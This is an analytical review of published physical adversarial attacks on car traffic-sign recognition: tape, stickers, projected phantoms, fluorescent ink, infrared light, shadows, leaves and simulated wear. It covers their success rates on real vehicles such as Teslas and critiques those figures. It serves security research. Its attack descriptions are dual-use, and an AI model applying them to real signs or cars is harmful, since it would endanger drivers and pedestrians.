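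The team built on the method that Sitawarin and colleagues had used for their printed signs and allowed only shades of grey in the perturbation. The altered signs looked worn or sun-bleached.

Morgulis and colleagues expected fewer than 5% of their altered signs to fool a system they knew nothing about. To avoid printing hundreds of full-size signs to find those few, they first showed about 1,500 on a television screen, photographed them from 7 to 15 metres away and ran a second classifier on the photographs. About 100 signs fooled this classifier in more than 90% of the views in which it classified the unaltered version correctly. The researchers picked a smaller set of these by hand and printed it.

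Researchers placed printed altered signs, mixed with plain ones, around a test track in the Negev desert in Israel. They recorded the readings of a car they did not name as it drove several laps at 30 to 70 km/h over several hours. About 40% of the altered signs fooled the system, and those signs did so on almost every lap.

This figure is a share of signs, not passes, and includes only signs that had met strict selection criteria. The researchers also counted it as a success when the sign reader unexpectedly froze for about a minute, because this disabled the system. The share of signs that made the car report a wrong speed limit may therefore be lower. They counted it as a failure when the car ignored a sign, although this would have satisfied an attacker who wanted to hide the speed limit.

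### Tape on a "35" sign

The best-known test came from the security company McAfee, whose researchers spent 18 months on the subject. According to *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), they first repeated the academic sticker attacks with a webcam and their own classifier. They then switched from stop signs to speed limit signs, because cars on the market did not yet brake for stop signs.

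The researchers tested two Teslas built in 2016, a Model S and a Model X, both with a camera system from the Israeli company Mobileye that used its EyeQ3 chip. Four stickers, which the researchers had designed using a classifier they had built themselves, made the Model X read a 35 mph sign as 85. The researchers then removed stickers one at a time to see when the error would stop, but it persisted. In the end, a single strip of black tape about 5 cm long, which lengthened the middle stroke of the 3, was enough to cause the error.

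The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020) reports that the researchers tested the Model X 125 times over four days with different stickers. They used the tape in 43 of these tests, and it caused the misreading in 25 of them, or 58%. With so few tests, the true rate could be between about 43% and 72%.

The misreading could also change the car's speed. In these Teslas, double-tapping the cruise control lever set the target speed to the limit that the camera had read. Every time the camera had misread the sign, a double tap made the car start to accelerate towards 85 mph. In the demonstration, the driver braked at about 50 mph. Headlines about a Tesla "accelerating by 50 miles per hour" give the difference between the real and misread speed limits, not how much the car sped up in the video.

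McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about the problem in the autumn of 2019. Tesla acknowledged the findings but said it would not fix that generation of hardware, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020). Newer Teslas no longer used Mobileye cameras, and McAfee wrote that they did not seem to read speed limit signs at the time. In testing that McAfee called "very limited", a 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera read the taped sign correctly.

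Stumpf (2020), in *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla*, estimated that about 50,000 Teslas had the vulnerable camera. Other makers, including Audi, Mazda and Nissan, had used the same chip, but nobody seemed to have tested their cars with the tape. Those cars might not have responded as the Teslas did, since each maker decides what its cars do with a sign reading.

### Would the tape fool a person?

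In CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*, a Mobileye spokesperson dismissed the test, arguing that human drivers could also misread the altered sign as 85. The spokesperson added that Mobileye had designed the system to support human drivers, and that self-driving cars would also use maps and other data to check the camera's readings.

The first argument has some merit. Lengthening the middle stroke of a 3 makes it look more like an 8, and a driver who glances at the sign from far away might misread it. If most people did, the taped sign would simply be an altered sign, not an adversarial example. McAfee's evidence against this is informal. Many people who saw the sign did not notice the alteration, which suggests that they read 35, but they could also have read 85 without suspecting a change. Neither company reported a test in which drivers read the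 sign from a moving car.

In McAfee's brief test, Mobileye's newer camera read the taped sign correctly, and Mobileye told McAfee that recent versions handle such cases. This is evidence against the argument that the tape made the 3 indistinguishable from an 8. It isn't conclusive, because the newer system might have rejected 85 using other information, such as a map.

Even if Mobileye is right that a person could misread the digit, a driver who did so would still have reason to doubt the number. Limits of 85 mph are rare in the United States, and a road with a limit of 35 usually doesn't look like a place to drive at 85. The Tesla accepted the number as a target speed without making this check, a second mistake that a person would probably not have made.

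The argument about the system's purpose is more convincing. The driver had to switch on the cruise control, could see "85" on the display and could brake at any time. Stumpf points out that the tape could not make a Tesla ram stopped traffic, because the cruise control also kept its distance from cars ahead. But the chance to notice the error and brake offers little protection to a driver who trusts the display and looks away.

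### Signs made of light

Another group, at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, showed cars unperturbed images of ordinary signs where no physical signs existed. The researchers call these images phantoms. They first described the idea in *MobilBye* (2019), and a later version appears in *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector*, by Nassi, Nassi and colleagues.

Researchers tested the Mobileye 630 PRO, a camera and small display that owners can add to a car. It warns the driver but never brakes or steers. They fitted it to a Renault Captur, drove towards a white screen at about 25 km/h and projected speed limit signs onto it. The unit accepted signs in the wrong colours and recognised some only 16 cm across. It rejected all seven wrong shapes they tried, including a triangle and a star. It could recognise a sign that appeared for a tenth of a second, and the projections worked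 best in the evening and at night.

The team also projected 21 numbers, most of which aren't speed limits on any road. Their table shows that the unit ignored 15 of the 21, but it displayed 88 as 80 and 190 as 110. Nassi and colleagues nevertheless concluded that it doesn't ignore incorrect limits.

On a street with a 30 km/h limit, the researchers then projected a sign onto a building from a drone. The display in the passing Renault changed to 90 km/h.

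A person who noticed the patch of light would also read "90", but would be unlikely to take it for an official sign. The unit mistook a picture of a sign for a real one. Mobileye's executives told Ars Technica, which published *Signs from above*, that this revealed no flaw. They counted an input as spoofing only if a human wouldn't be expected to recognise it as an attack. The company's answer about the tape also ruled out changes that mislead people, so few kinds of change would count. The grey perturbations on the Negev track still would, because they looked like wear.

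Phantoms had a more serious effect on a Tesla Model X, because its Autopilot system could brake. In a campus road test described in *Demo* (2021), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues used a 42-inch screen in place of a digital billboard. They hid a stop sign in the corner of an advertisement for half a second, and the Tesla stopped in the middle of the road. The paper describes this as a demonstration and gives no success rate.

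The WIRED article *Split-Second 'Phantom' Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot*, reposted by the university group Cyber@BGU, reports that phantom images shown for 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla and that images shown for an eighth of a second fooled the Mobileye unit. *Phantom of the ADAS*, the project page by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, gives an eighth of a second for the Tesla too.

The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which measure distance, but they detected no object where the camera detected one. The researchers think the car followed a "better safe than sorry" policy and acted on the camera's detection alone. Tesla told the researchers that Autopilot is for attentive drivers with their hands on the wheel.

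Charlie Miller, who led vehicle security at the driverless-car company Cruise, told WIRED that the trick would not have worked on most truly autonomous cars because they also use lidar. The researchers did not test such cars. Miller's argument is plausible for a projected pedestrian, since lidar would detect nobody there. It is less clear that lidar would help with a sign on a billboard, where it would detect a flat surface whether or not the sign was real. Nassi also warned that a car that ignores everything its other sensors can't confirm will probably have some other kinds of accidents.

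### One new car in 2022

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) returned to altered signs in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, designing them to attack the detector YOLO v5. They filmed the printed signs from a vehicle moving at 20 to 30 km/h on a sunny day. They also ran four other detectors on separate recordings to test how well the attacks transferred. The table gives the share of frames in which each attack succeeded.

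| Attack | YOLO v5, driving | Faster R-CNN | SSD | RetinaNet | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a sign | 96.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% | 71.0% | 97.6% |
| Fake a sign | 60.5% | 54.7% | 28.2% | 11.9% | 19.7% |
| Any wrong sign | 90.5% | 99.8% | 100% | 52.2% | 47.8% |
| One chosen wrong sign | 92.9% | 58.6% | 46.4% | 2.0% | 0% |

The last row shows the kind of attack that would make a detector read a left-turn sign as a U-turn sign. It hardly ever worked on two of the four other detectors. Jia and colleagues explain that such a pattern has to remove the features of the real sign and imitate those of another, which is harder than removing features alone.

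Researchers tested an unnamed 2021 car model that could read only speed limit signs and displayed each limit after passing the sign. They drove it past two altered signs for a limit of 40, one designed to hide the sign and the other to make the car mistake it for a different sign. The car did not display 40 in either case. The researchers called this potentially life-threatening for autonomous vehicles.

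The evidence from the car is much weaker than the evidence in the table. Jia's team told Wang and colleagues that it had tried each attack on the car only once. A sign that worked only half the time could easily succeed in a single attempt. The success rates above 90% that the paper's conclusion highlights are for YOLO v5, not the car. The researchers report only that the correct speed limit did not appear, so the car may have missed the signs rather than misread them.

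### Four cars on a parking roof

Each of these tests involved one make of car or one camera system, so none could show how common the weakness is. Wang and colleagues carried out the first large measurement and presented their results in February 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars from the model years 2023 and 2024. The four were among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. To protect the makers, the researchers don't reveal which of these five models they left out.

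The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts all sales by the five brands, although the researchers tested only one model from each of four of them, and different models from one brand may have different cameras.

Wang and colleagues focused on hiding attacks and selected all three published methods that had already hidden real signs from unfamiliar networks. These were Eykholt and colleagues' version of the RP2 stickers for detectors, a 2019 method by Zhao and colleagues, and Jia's method. None of the teams had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. They designed each attack on two networks, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN.

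The targets were stop signs and 25 mph signs. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, and one car could read both. The five pairs of car and sign, three methods and two networks gave 30 combinations. The researchers tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when a driver would need it.

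The cars displayed the plain signs every time. Two of the 30 combinations always hid the sign and the other 28 never did, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The average reported in the original papers was 51.6% for transfer between academic networks.

Both successful attacks used a stop sign and worked on the same car, the one that could read both types of sign. One used the RP2 method with Faster R-CNN, and the other used Zhao's method with YOLO v5. The RP2 result is surprising because the original paper reported a transfer rate of only 18.9%. But the same stickers had no effect on the other car that read stop signs, and no attack hid the speed limit sign from any car. Jia's method, which had the highest reported transfer rate at 89.8%, failed in all its tests.

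Three runs per combination is a small sample. An attack that works only about 37% of the time could succeed in all three runs, and one that works 63% of the time could fail in all three. Still, none of the 30 combinations had a mixed result, which would be unlikely if many of them had middling success rates.

Wang and colleagues can only guess why one car was vulnerable. Its maker may have made the stop-sign reader stricter to avoid false alarms, or may still have been using an older network. Maps probably did not protect the other cars, because no map would include signs newly put up on a car park roof. Wang and colleagues informed the makers of all four cars.

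The low speed probably made the attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. A car needs about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than four seconds at 30 mph. The cars tested on the roof therefore had about six times as long to detect each sign, and one detection can be enough to defeat an attack.

### A sign the car has already seen

Wang and colleagues discovered this last point while investigating the low success rate. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds and then took the sign away. After waiting up to a minute, they drove past the place where the sign had stood.

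Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. The cars that read speed limits displayed the new limit as they passed the empty spot, and the car that read both types kept showing the stop sign until it had passed. The fourth car, which read only stop signs, never retained the sign. Wang and colleagues call the behaviour of the first three spatial memorisation, because the car clears the sign from memory when it passes the sign's location rather than after a set time.

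To hide a sign from a car that remembers the signs it has recognised, an attack has to work during the whole approach. If the car recognises the sign for a second at 25 metres, a sticker that works perfectly once the car is within 20 metres is too late. The same memory helps an attacker who uses a fake sign, because the sign has to fool the car only once.

Memory doesn't explain the rooftop results, though. The car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, while the only car that the stickers fooled did have memory. To hide the stop sign from that car at 5 mph, the stickers must have worked almost continuously for about 20 seconds. Other differences between the systems evidently matter at least as much.

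### Success over a whole approach

Most earlier studies had averaged an attack's success over frames or distances, which can be misleading when a car remembers the signs it has detected. Wang and colleagues give the example of an attack that never works in the first half of the car's approach and always works in the second, for an average success rate of 50%. If the attack is meant to hide a real sign, its true success rate is zero, because the car detects the sign in the first half and remembers it. A fake sign with the same rates would succeed 100% of the time, because the car would always detect it in the second half.

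Their corrected measures extend this to any number of stretches. Suppose the car can detect a sign from a distance d. The researchers divide this distance into n equal stretches and measure the success rate in each one, f₁ to fₙ. The car drives at speed v and needs a time t to store a sign, so each stretch gives it k chances to do so:

k = d / (n × v × t)

hiding succeeds = f₁^k × f₂^k × … × fₙ^k

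faking succeeds = 1 − (1 − f₁)^k × (1 − f₂)^k × … × (1 − fₙ)^k

The first product is the probability that hiding works at every chance. The second formula is 1 minus the probability that a fake sign fails at every chance.

In an invented example, a car detects signs from 30 metres, drives at 10 metres per second and needs half a second to store a sign. With three stretches of 10 metres, k is 30 / (3 × 10 × 0.5) = 2.

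| | Hiding a real sign | Showing a fake sign |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 30 m | 90% | 10% |
| 10 to 20 m | 80% | 20% |
| 0 to 10 m | 60% | 40% |
| Simple average | 76.7% | 23.3% |
| Whole approach | 18.7% | 81.3% |

For the hiding attack, the result over the whole approach is (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6)², or 0.187. The fake sign fails in each stretch as often as the hiding attack succeeds, so its result is 1 − 0.187, or 0.813. The hiding attack's simple average is more than three times the fake sign's, but the fake sign's result over the whole approach is more than four times the hiding attack's.

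The formulas treat success in each stretch as independent, but a sticker that works at 12 metres will usually work at 11 metres too. If success in different stretches were as strongly correlated as these rates allow, hiding would succeed in 60% of approaches and faking in 40%. The real values probably lie between these and the ones in the table. Even with this correlation, the simple average overstates how often hiding succeeds and understates how often faking does.

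Wang and colleagues applied their measure to printed stop signs and academic detectors. They averaged the results over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to one second. The transfer figures are averages over six networks that they had not used to design the attacks.

| Hiding method | White-box, simple average | White-box, whole approach | Transfer, simple average | Transfer, whole approach |
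|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

An attack can fail if it works poorly over one part of the car's approach. In the white-box test, Jia's method hid the sign in 88.9% of frames in the last five metres but in only 3.1% between 15 and 20 metres. A car that remembers signs it has detected would almost certainly have stored this one before the last five metres.

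Zhao's team had also published a method for making fake signs. Under the corrected measure, it succeeded in 87.6% of white-box approaches and 64.2% of transfer approaches, far more often than the team's hiding attack. The hiding attack had scored higher on the simple averages.

These figures for fake signs come from academic networks, because the tests on the four cars covered only hiding real signs. UC Irvine (2025), where the researchers worked, blurs this difference in a statement that stickers can make nonexistent signs appear to some vehicles. It quotes Wang as saying that faking a stop sign is "much easier than we expected". The phantom experiments give this claim some support from real systems, since a Tesla and a Mobileye unit accepted signs shown for half a second or less. But those were ordinary pictures of signs, which a person would read the same way.

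### Which reading the car keeps

When a car reads a left-turn sign as a U-turn sign, it detects a real sign but misclassifies it, perhaps only at some distances. This differs from attacks that hide a real sign or make the car detect a fake one. Wang and colleagues did not test misclassification attacks, but they point out that the result would depend on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one in the car's memory.

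If an altered left-turn sign fools the classifier at 10 metres but not at 20 or 30 metres, a car that keeps its first reading would still store "turn left", while one that always updates its memory would switch to "U-turn" just before the junction. If the sign fools the classifier only from far away, the first car would store "U-turn" and the second would end up with "turn left". An attacker who doesn't know which rule a car follows would need a perturbation that works over the whole approach.

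The tests on production systems described here all involved speed limits or stop signs, which were the signs these systems could read. None used a turn sign, so the left-turn example remains untested on production cars.

### Crashes and deliberate attacks on the road

The studies, company statements and news reports on these tests, which date from 2019 to 2025, describe no crash caused by a deliberately altered sign. None of them mentions a search of accident records, so such a crash may still have happened.

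Nassi and colleagues wrote in 2021 that earlier sign attacks "have not appeared in the wild". They thought this was because the attacks were complicated and required someone to go to the sign. In Claims Journal (2020), Steve Povolny, the head of McAfee's threat research group, called it "quite improbable" that attackers would use such methods before truly autonomous cars existed. Both remarks predate the spread of driverless taxis, which are now common in some cities. Waymo alone provided more than 150,000 rides a week by early 2025, according to UC Irvine.

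The lack of known cases fits the test results. An attacker who puts a sticker on a stop sign can't know which cars will pass, and most of the tested cars would have read the sign correctly. In cars that only display the speed limit, a misreading would also rarely cause a crash by itself.

An attack could easily go unnoticed. A driver who brakes in time may never learn why the car sped up, and the police might mistake a sticker for vandalism or blame a crash on the driver's inattention. A projected sign leaves nothing at the roadside. To identify an attack, investigators would need the car's record of what it read, preferably with the camera images, and a reason to compare them with the sign.

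## Light, ink, leaves and wear

A sticker on a sign can be noticed by anyone, and it affects every car that passes. Since 2021, many researchers have looked for changes without these drawbacks. Some use light that an attacker can switch on for a single car, or light that cameras record but people can't see. Others use things people expect to find on a sign, such as a shadow, a leaf or rust. Rust also forms without an attacker, so this research matters for ordinary road safety as well as for security.

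### Competing with daylight

In 2021, Lovisotto and colleagues projected a misleading pattern, or perturbation, onto a real traffic sign. The earlier phantom signs of Nassi and colleagues were ordinary pictures of signs, not perturbations.

A projector can only add light, so its effect depends on how much light, measured in lux, already falls on the sign. Sunrise on a clear day gives roughly 400 lux, a dull overcast day 1,000, and full daylight 10,000 or more. Adding 500 lux to one patch of a sign makes that patch 2.25 times as bright at sunrise but at most 1.05 times as bright in full daylight.

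People can also see the pattern. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *ITPATCH* that such a light source is easy to trace, and they put the projector's price at $1,500 to about $44,000.

### Stripes from a flickering lamp

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, hid the pattern in rapidly flickering light. Car cameras commonly use a CMOS sensor, which exposes a picture row by row. A lamp that flickers during the exposure brightens some rows more than others, so the picture shows coloured stripes. The eye can't follow flicker faster than about 50 to 90 cycles per second, so a person sees a steadily lit sign.

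The value the camera records for a pixel is

value in ambient light + value added by the lamp at full power × share of the row's exposure with the lamp on

Suppose ambient light gives a white part of the sign a red value of 100, and a red lamp at full power would add 60. If the lamp is on half the time, the camera may record 160 in some rows and 100 in others. A person sees the average, equivalent to 130 everywhere.

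The formula also implies that the stripes disappear if one row's exposure lasts for many flickers, because every row then records nearly the same average. Cameras use short exposures in bright light, which keeps the stripes sharp, but the lamp then contributes a smaller share of the light.

The car reads the sign many times, so a single striped picture would achieve little. The stripes drift up or down from frame to frame unless the flicker repeats in step with the camera, and the sign moves and grows in the picture as the car approaches. Guo and colleagues therefore tracked the car and kept adjusting the lamp. This held the stripes still, but their position on the sign was left to chance, so the attacker could not choose which wrong answer the classifier gave. On an outdoor test road, this untargeted version succeeded in up to 94% of frames.

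A targeted version had a success rate of up to 97%. It needed a sensor clipped to the camera's power cable to detect when each frame began, so an attacker would first have to get into the car, for example with the help of a dishonest garage. Both versions also required the attacker to be able to run the car's classifier beforehand. The camera was a model from the reference design of Baidu's Apollo driving system, so the optical effect should occur in real vehicles. But both percentages are best results, and the test did not include a production car's own sign-recognition system.

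### Ink that glows under ultraviolet light

Yuan and colleagues used fluorescent ink, which is transparent under ordinary light. Its molecules absorb ultraviolet light, lose a little of the energy as heat and release the rest as light at a longer wavelength that people and cameras can see. An attacker could apply the ink in advance and switch on an ultraviolet lamp only when a particular car approaches.

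The word "invisible" in the paper's full title therefore describes the ink before the attack. The ultraviolet beam is also invisible, but the glow can be seen. In one series of tests, the glowing circle was 28 cm across, almost half the width of the 60 cm sign. A driver would probably notice it but might not recognize it as an attack. The ink also became slightly visible over five days, though Yuan and colleagues judged it too faint for passing drivers to see.

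The researchers chose the circles by simulating ink of different colours, sizes and positions and running a black-box search for combinations that misled a network. They then put the ink on real signs on a closed road and filmed them with the cameras of a Tesla Model Y. They ran the videos through their own networks on a computer, so the results don't describe Tesla's software.

The table gives the share of frames in which three of these attacks succeeded. The first attack used the ink to draw a border on a blank sign so that the detector would identify it as a stop sign.

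| Light on the sign | Fake stop sign (YOLOv3) | Hidden sign (YOLOv3) | Misread sign (ResNet50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 lux | 98.31% | 91.59% | 100% |
| 1,000 lux | 95.22% | 69.19% | 94.26% |
| 3,000 lux | 89.63% | 31.48% | 84.12% |

*The Fluorescent Veil* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2025), the NeurIPS version, summarises the attack with a success rate of 98.31% in low light. In the 2024 results, that figure is the rate at which YOLOv3 misread a blank sign as a stop sign. Hiding a real sign was harder. Faster R-CNN resisted this slightly better than YOLOv3 did, and the attack succeeded against it 87.81% of the time at 200 lux and 25.92% at 3,000 lux.

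The 2024 paper states that fake signs work even in clear daylight, but its brightest test was at 3,000 lux, well below full daylight. Speed also reduced the success rate, which for fake signs on Faster R-CNN fell from 91% with the car standing still to 77% at 15 km/h, the highest speed tested. The lamp was two metres from the sign in these tests, and it has to be close because air absorbs and scatters ultraviolet light.

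The researchers also tried switching the lamp on for only one of several passing cars. The attack mostly worked on that car but failed while it was still far from the sign. A car that had already stored the correct reading might keep it, as three of the four production cars that Wang and colleagues tested did with signs they had recognised.

### Infrared light and the missing filter

Infrared light can stay invisible to people during the attack. The eye responds to wavelengths up to about 760 nanometres, while silicon camera sensors also detect near-infrared light between roughly 780 and 1,000 nanometres. The sensor has no separate channel for this light and adds most of it to the red values, so the lit parts of a sign look red, purple or magenta in the picture but unchanged to a person.

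In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, presented in February 2026, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues shone an infrared lamp at a sign through a film patterned with small squares. The squares kept the infrared light off parts of the sign, and the rest shifted in colour. Earlier infrared attacks could cause only an arbitrary error, but this one could target a chosen class. The pattern search was again black-box.

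In simulations on GTSRB pictures, the attack worked well up to about 3,000 lux and then failed quickly:

| Light on the sign | Speed limit read as the lowest limit | Speed limit read as the highest limit | Stop sign read as a speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lux | 96.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| 2,000 lux | 92.5% | 99.6% | 69.2% |
| 3,000 lux | 81.4% | 95.9% | 57.2% |
| 4,000 lux | 41.1% | 62.7% | 15.1% |
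| 5,000 lux | 4.7% | 10.4% | 1.3% |

Making a classifier misread one speed limit sign as another was easier than making it misread a stop sign as a speed limit sign, probably because speed limit signs look so alike.

Zimmer and colleagues physically tested ten patterns for each kind of error. In a car park at about 1,000 lux, all ten made the classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit. Nine made it read a speed limit as lower than it was, and eight made it read one as higher. It read a yield sign as a priority road sign in 70% of cases, which would reverse who has to give way. When the researchers drove towards the signs at 30 km/h from 30 metres away, 84% to 98% of frames showed the intended effect, depending on the type of error. In these driving tests, the untargeted attack did no better than the targeted ones, even though any wrong answer counts as a success for it. Zimmer and colleagues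 attribute some of the variation to small differences in the car's path and to tests that lasted several hours.

Infrared attacks require a camera without an infrared filter, and researchers disagree about how common such cameras are. Yuan and colleagues write that most commercial cameras have the filter, which would make the attacks easy to stop. Zimmer and colleagues write that many carmakers leave it out because it makes cameras perform worse in the dark and lane markings harder to detect. They name the Tesla Model 3 and systems from Mobileye and Mercedes. Both claims could be true if car cameras differ from commercial cameras in general. Driving production cars past an infrared-lit sign would give better evidence than either group's references, but Zimmer and colleagues used a small hobby camera for most tests and an automotive camera module for one. They reported their findings to Mercedes,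 Mobileye and Tesla, and to the sensor makers Sony and OnSemi.

Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, replaced the fixed pattern with a rotating blade carrying infrared lights. As the blade spins, the lights trace out a shape, in the way that a sparkler waved in the dark seems to draw a line. The attacker can change the shape or switch the lights off from a distance. To record the whole shape, the camera's exposure has to last at least as long as one turn:

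exposure time ≥ 1 / turns per second

With a blade that turns 30 times a second, the attack needs a camera exposure of a thirtieth of a second. Cameras normally use an exposure that long only in dim light, so the attack is limited to dawn and night. Kühr and colleagues tested it on two signs and 12 networks at distances of up to 20 metres and report high success rates. The infrared light is invisible, but a passer-by might notice the fan on the sign.

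### A shadow that grows during the approach

A shadow on a sign is visible to both people and cameras. People are used to shadows and still read the symbol underneath, but a classifier may mistake the darker pixels for part of another sign. Zhong and colleagues showed in 2022 that a triangular shadow could mislead sign classifiers in single images.

*Attention-Aware Temporal Adversarial Shadows on Traffic Sign Sequences*, by MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, extended the idea in 2025 to a car's whole approach to a sign, using GTSRB's sequences of 30 pictures per sign. For each sequence, the researchers searched for one triangular or four-sided shadow and enlarged it step by step from the first picture to the last. A second network estimated which parts of the sign matter most for recognition, and steering the shadow towards those parts raised the attack's success rate by 11 to 18 percentage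 points.

An attack counted as successful if the classifier misread at least a set number of the 30 pictures. Without shadows, the classifier read 97.3% of the pictures correctly.

| Pictures misread | Sequences, triangle | Sequences, four-sided shape |
|---|---|---|
| At least 17 of 30 | 84.2% | 87.5% |
| At least 27 of 30 | 64.2% | 68.3% |
| At least 29 of 30 | 52.3% | 56.9% |

The classifier misread 17 of the 30 pictures, a majority, so a simple vote would often fail to correct the error. Voting might still help if the wrong answers differ. If the 17 errors were spread over three other classes, for example, the correct class could get the most votes with 13.

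In the leading example, according to its caption, a shadow changed class 36, "go straight", into class 40, "turn right". These names don't match the usual GTSRB list, in which class 36 is "go straight or right" and class 40 is the roundabout sign. If the numbers are correct, the classifier mistook a sign with a straight and a right-hand arrow for one with three curved arrows in a circle. With either set of names, the error is like reading a left-turn sign as a U-turn, because the classifier reports a real direction sign with the wrong direction.

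All these shadows were digital, and they grew in a way that would be unlikely on a real road. The software cropped each picture to the sign and resized it, so a shadow that stayed still on the sign would cover the same part of every crop. To grow within the crop, a shadow would have to spread across the sign during the few seconds of the approach. The sun moves much too slowly for that, though a passing lorry might cast a moving shadow. A fixed shadow would be a more realistic test, and might work better or worse.

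### The worst place for a leaf

An attack with a leaf needs no special camera or lighting, and a leaf found on a sign could have come from a nearby tree. In *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, Etim and Szefer (2024) pasted pictures of maple, oak and poplar leaves onto photographs of five American signs. A program tried each leaf in many positions, at eight angles and in sizes from 10% to 50% of the sign's area, and kept the placement that made the classifier most confident in a wrong answer. The classifier was a small network trained on the 16 most common signs in the LISA dataset.

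| Sign | Maple | Oak | Poplar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Stop | Pedestrian crossing (59%) | Correct | Correct |
| Turn right | Pedestrian crossing (63%) | Signal ahead (42%) | Added lane (38%) |
| Pedestrian crossing | Signal ahead (78%) | Signal ahead (80%) | Signal ahead (82%) |
| Merge | Pedestrian crossing (97%) | Pedestrian crossing (97%) | Pedestrian crossing (97%) |

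The leaves caused an error in 10 of the 15 combinations. The classifier misread the right-turn sign with every leaf, but differently each time and mostly with low confidence. Eykholt and colleagues got similar results when they altered the arrow on a right-turn sign, which appears in few LISA images. The classifier seems to have learned this sign poorly.

For each of the 15 combinations, the program needed only one harmful placement among all those it tried. A leaf that lands at random will usually land somewhere else, so 10 out of 15 is not the chance that a falling leaf will make a car misread a sign. At the largest size, a leaf could also hide so much of the symbol that people would have trouble reading it. Etim and Szefer did not test randomly placed leaves or human readers.

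Etim and Szefer (2025), in *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, then looked for a single position where a plain black or white rectangle would make classifiers misread every sign. An attacker could use the same sticker everywhere without studying each sign. Earlier sticker attacks, such as those of Eykholt and colleagues, needed a separate design for each sign. The researchers edited pictures from Google Street View to avoid tampering with real signs.

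The best black sticker measured 40% by 50% of the sign's dimensions, covering up to a fifth of the square around the sign. With this sticker, the classifier read all three test signs, "stop", "yield" and "merge", as "pedestrian crossing", with confidences of 87%, 65% and 88%. No single white sticker worked on all three, because the classifier could still read "yield". The researchers also tried pairs in every combination of black and white, and only the all-white pair failed, again on "yield".

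Three pictures and one network are weak evidence for a claim about any street sign. Over all the stickers and pairs, 15 of the 16 misreadings were "pedestrian crossing", which was also the most frequent wrong answer for "merge" and "stop" with a leaf. Etim and Szefer treated the network as a black box and did not explain this pattern. "Pedestrian crossing" is one of the most common signs in LISA, so the network may simply default to it when something covers part of a sign. If so, the stickers exploit a tendency of this one classifier, and a network trained on other pictures might default to a different sign or to none.

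### Damage designed to mislead

Unlike leaves and shadows, rust and peeling paint stay on a sign until somebody replaces it. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied whether such damage could mislead a classifier while looking natural. They call their method AdvWT.

The attack uses a network trained on 2,272 photographs of damaged signs and 2,257 of undamaged ones to turn a clean sign into a worn one. The network represents each kind of damage as a list of numbers called the style code. Changing the code changes the cracks, fading, dirt or corrosion in the picture, but training encourages the network to preserve the sign's symbol. The attack starts with a random code and generates 30 variations of it. If none causes an error, it continues from the one that came closest and allows larger changes, for up to 15 rounds. The attacker needs only the classifier's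 confidence scores.

The researchers tested the attack on eight networks, using a mixed set of pictures with 14 kinds of sign and a selection of clear GTSRB pictures with ten. They also ran three earlier attacks that use light or shadow. Thirty-two people rated how realistic the pictures looked, from 1 (highly unrealistic) to 5 (highly realistic). The error rates are averages over the eight networks.

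| Change to the picture | Misread, mixed set | Misread, GTSRB selection | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 3.8% | 4.17 |
| Laser beam | 70.1% | 59.7% | 2.17 |
| Shadow | 81.4% | 73.5% | 1.66 |
| Reflected light | 86.5% | 85.4% | – |
| Simulated wear | 91.4% | 93.3% | 3.66 |

(For the unaltered mixed set, the paper prints an average of 15.23%, but its eight individual figures average 9.6%.)

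The simulated wear looked almost as realistic as the real signs, but the shadows looked less realistic than the laser beams, which suggests that people don't accept every dark patch on a sign as a shadow. The raters judged only how natural each picture looked, not which sign it showed. Irshad and colleagues also set the maximum damage strength so that about 98% of attacks would succeed, and did not check whether people could still read the signs at that strength. People might therefore misread some of the signs too, in which case those pictures would not be adversarial examples.

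When the researchers tested damage designed against one network on the others, the average error rate was 45% to 64% on the mixed set and 28% to 41% on the GTSRB selection. The damage transferred well compared with the earlier attacks, though some of these errors would have happened without any damage.

The evidence from physical signs is slight. The researchers printed a clean and a damaged version of one sign, a speed limit of 50, and photographed them with a phone indoors and outdoors. They published examples in which the classifier misread the damaged print, but did not report how often this happened. In digital tests with fog, snow and blur, the classifier kept misreading damaged speed limit signs for 80 and 100. In one of these examples, its confidence in the wrong answer was 20%, and fog reduced it to 14%, so a car that ignores low-confidence readings would have discarded both readings.

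### Damage that just happens

A search that tries hundreds of versions of a damaged sign and keeps the worst one can succeed even if ordinary damage is fairly harmless. Suppose each version has a 10% chance of causing an error, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 30 versions does so is

1 − 0.9³⁰ = 95.8%

Variations of the same damage are not independent, so the true figure would be lower. Still, the calculation shows that designed damage can succeed more than 90% of the time even when damage that nobody selected causes errors around 10% of the time.

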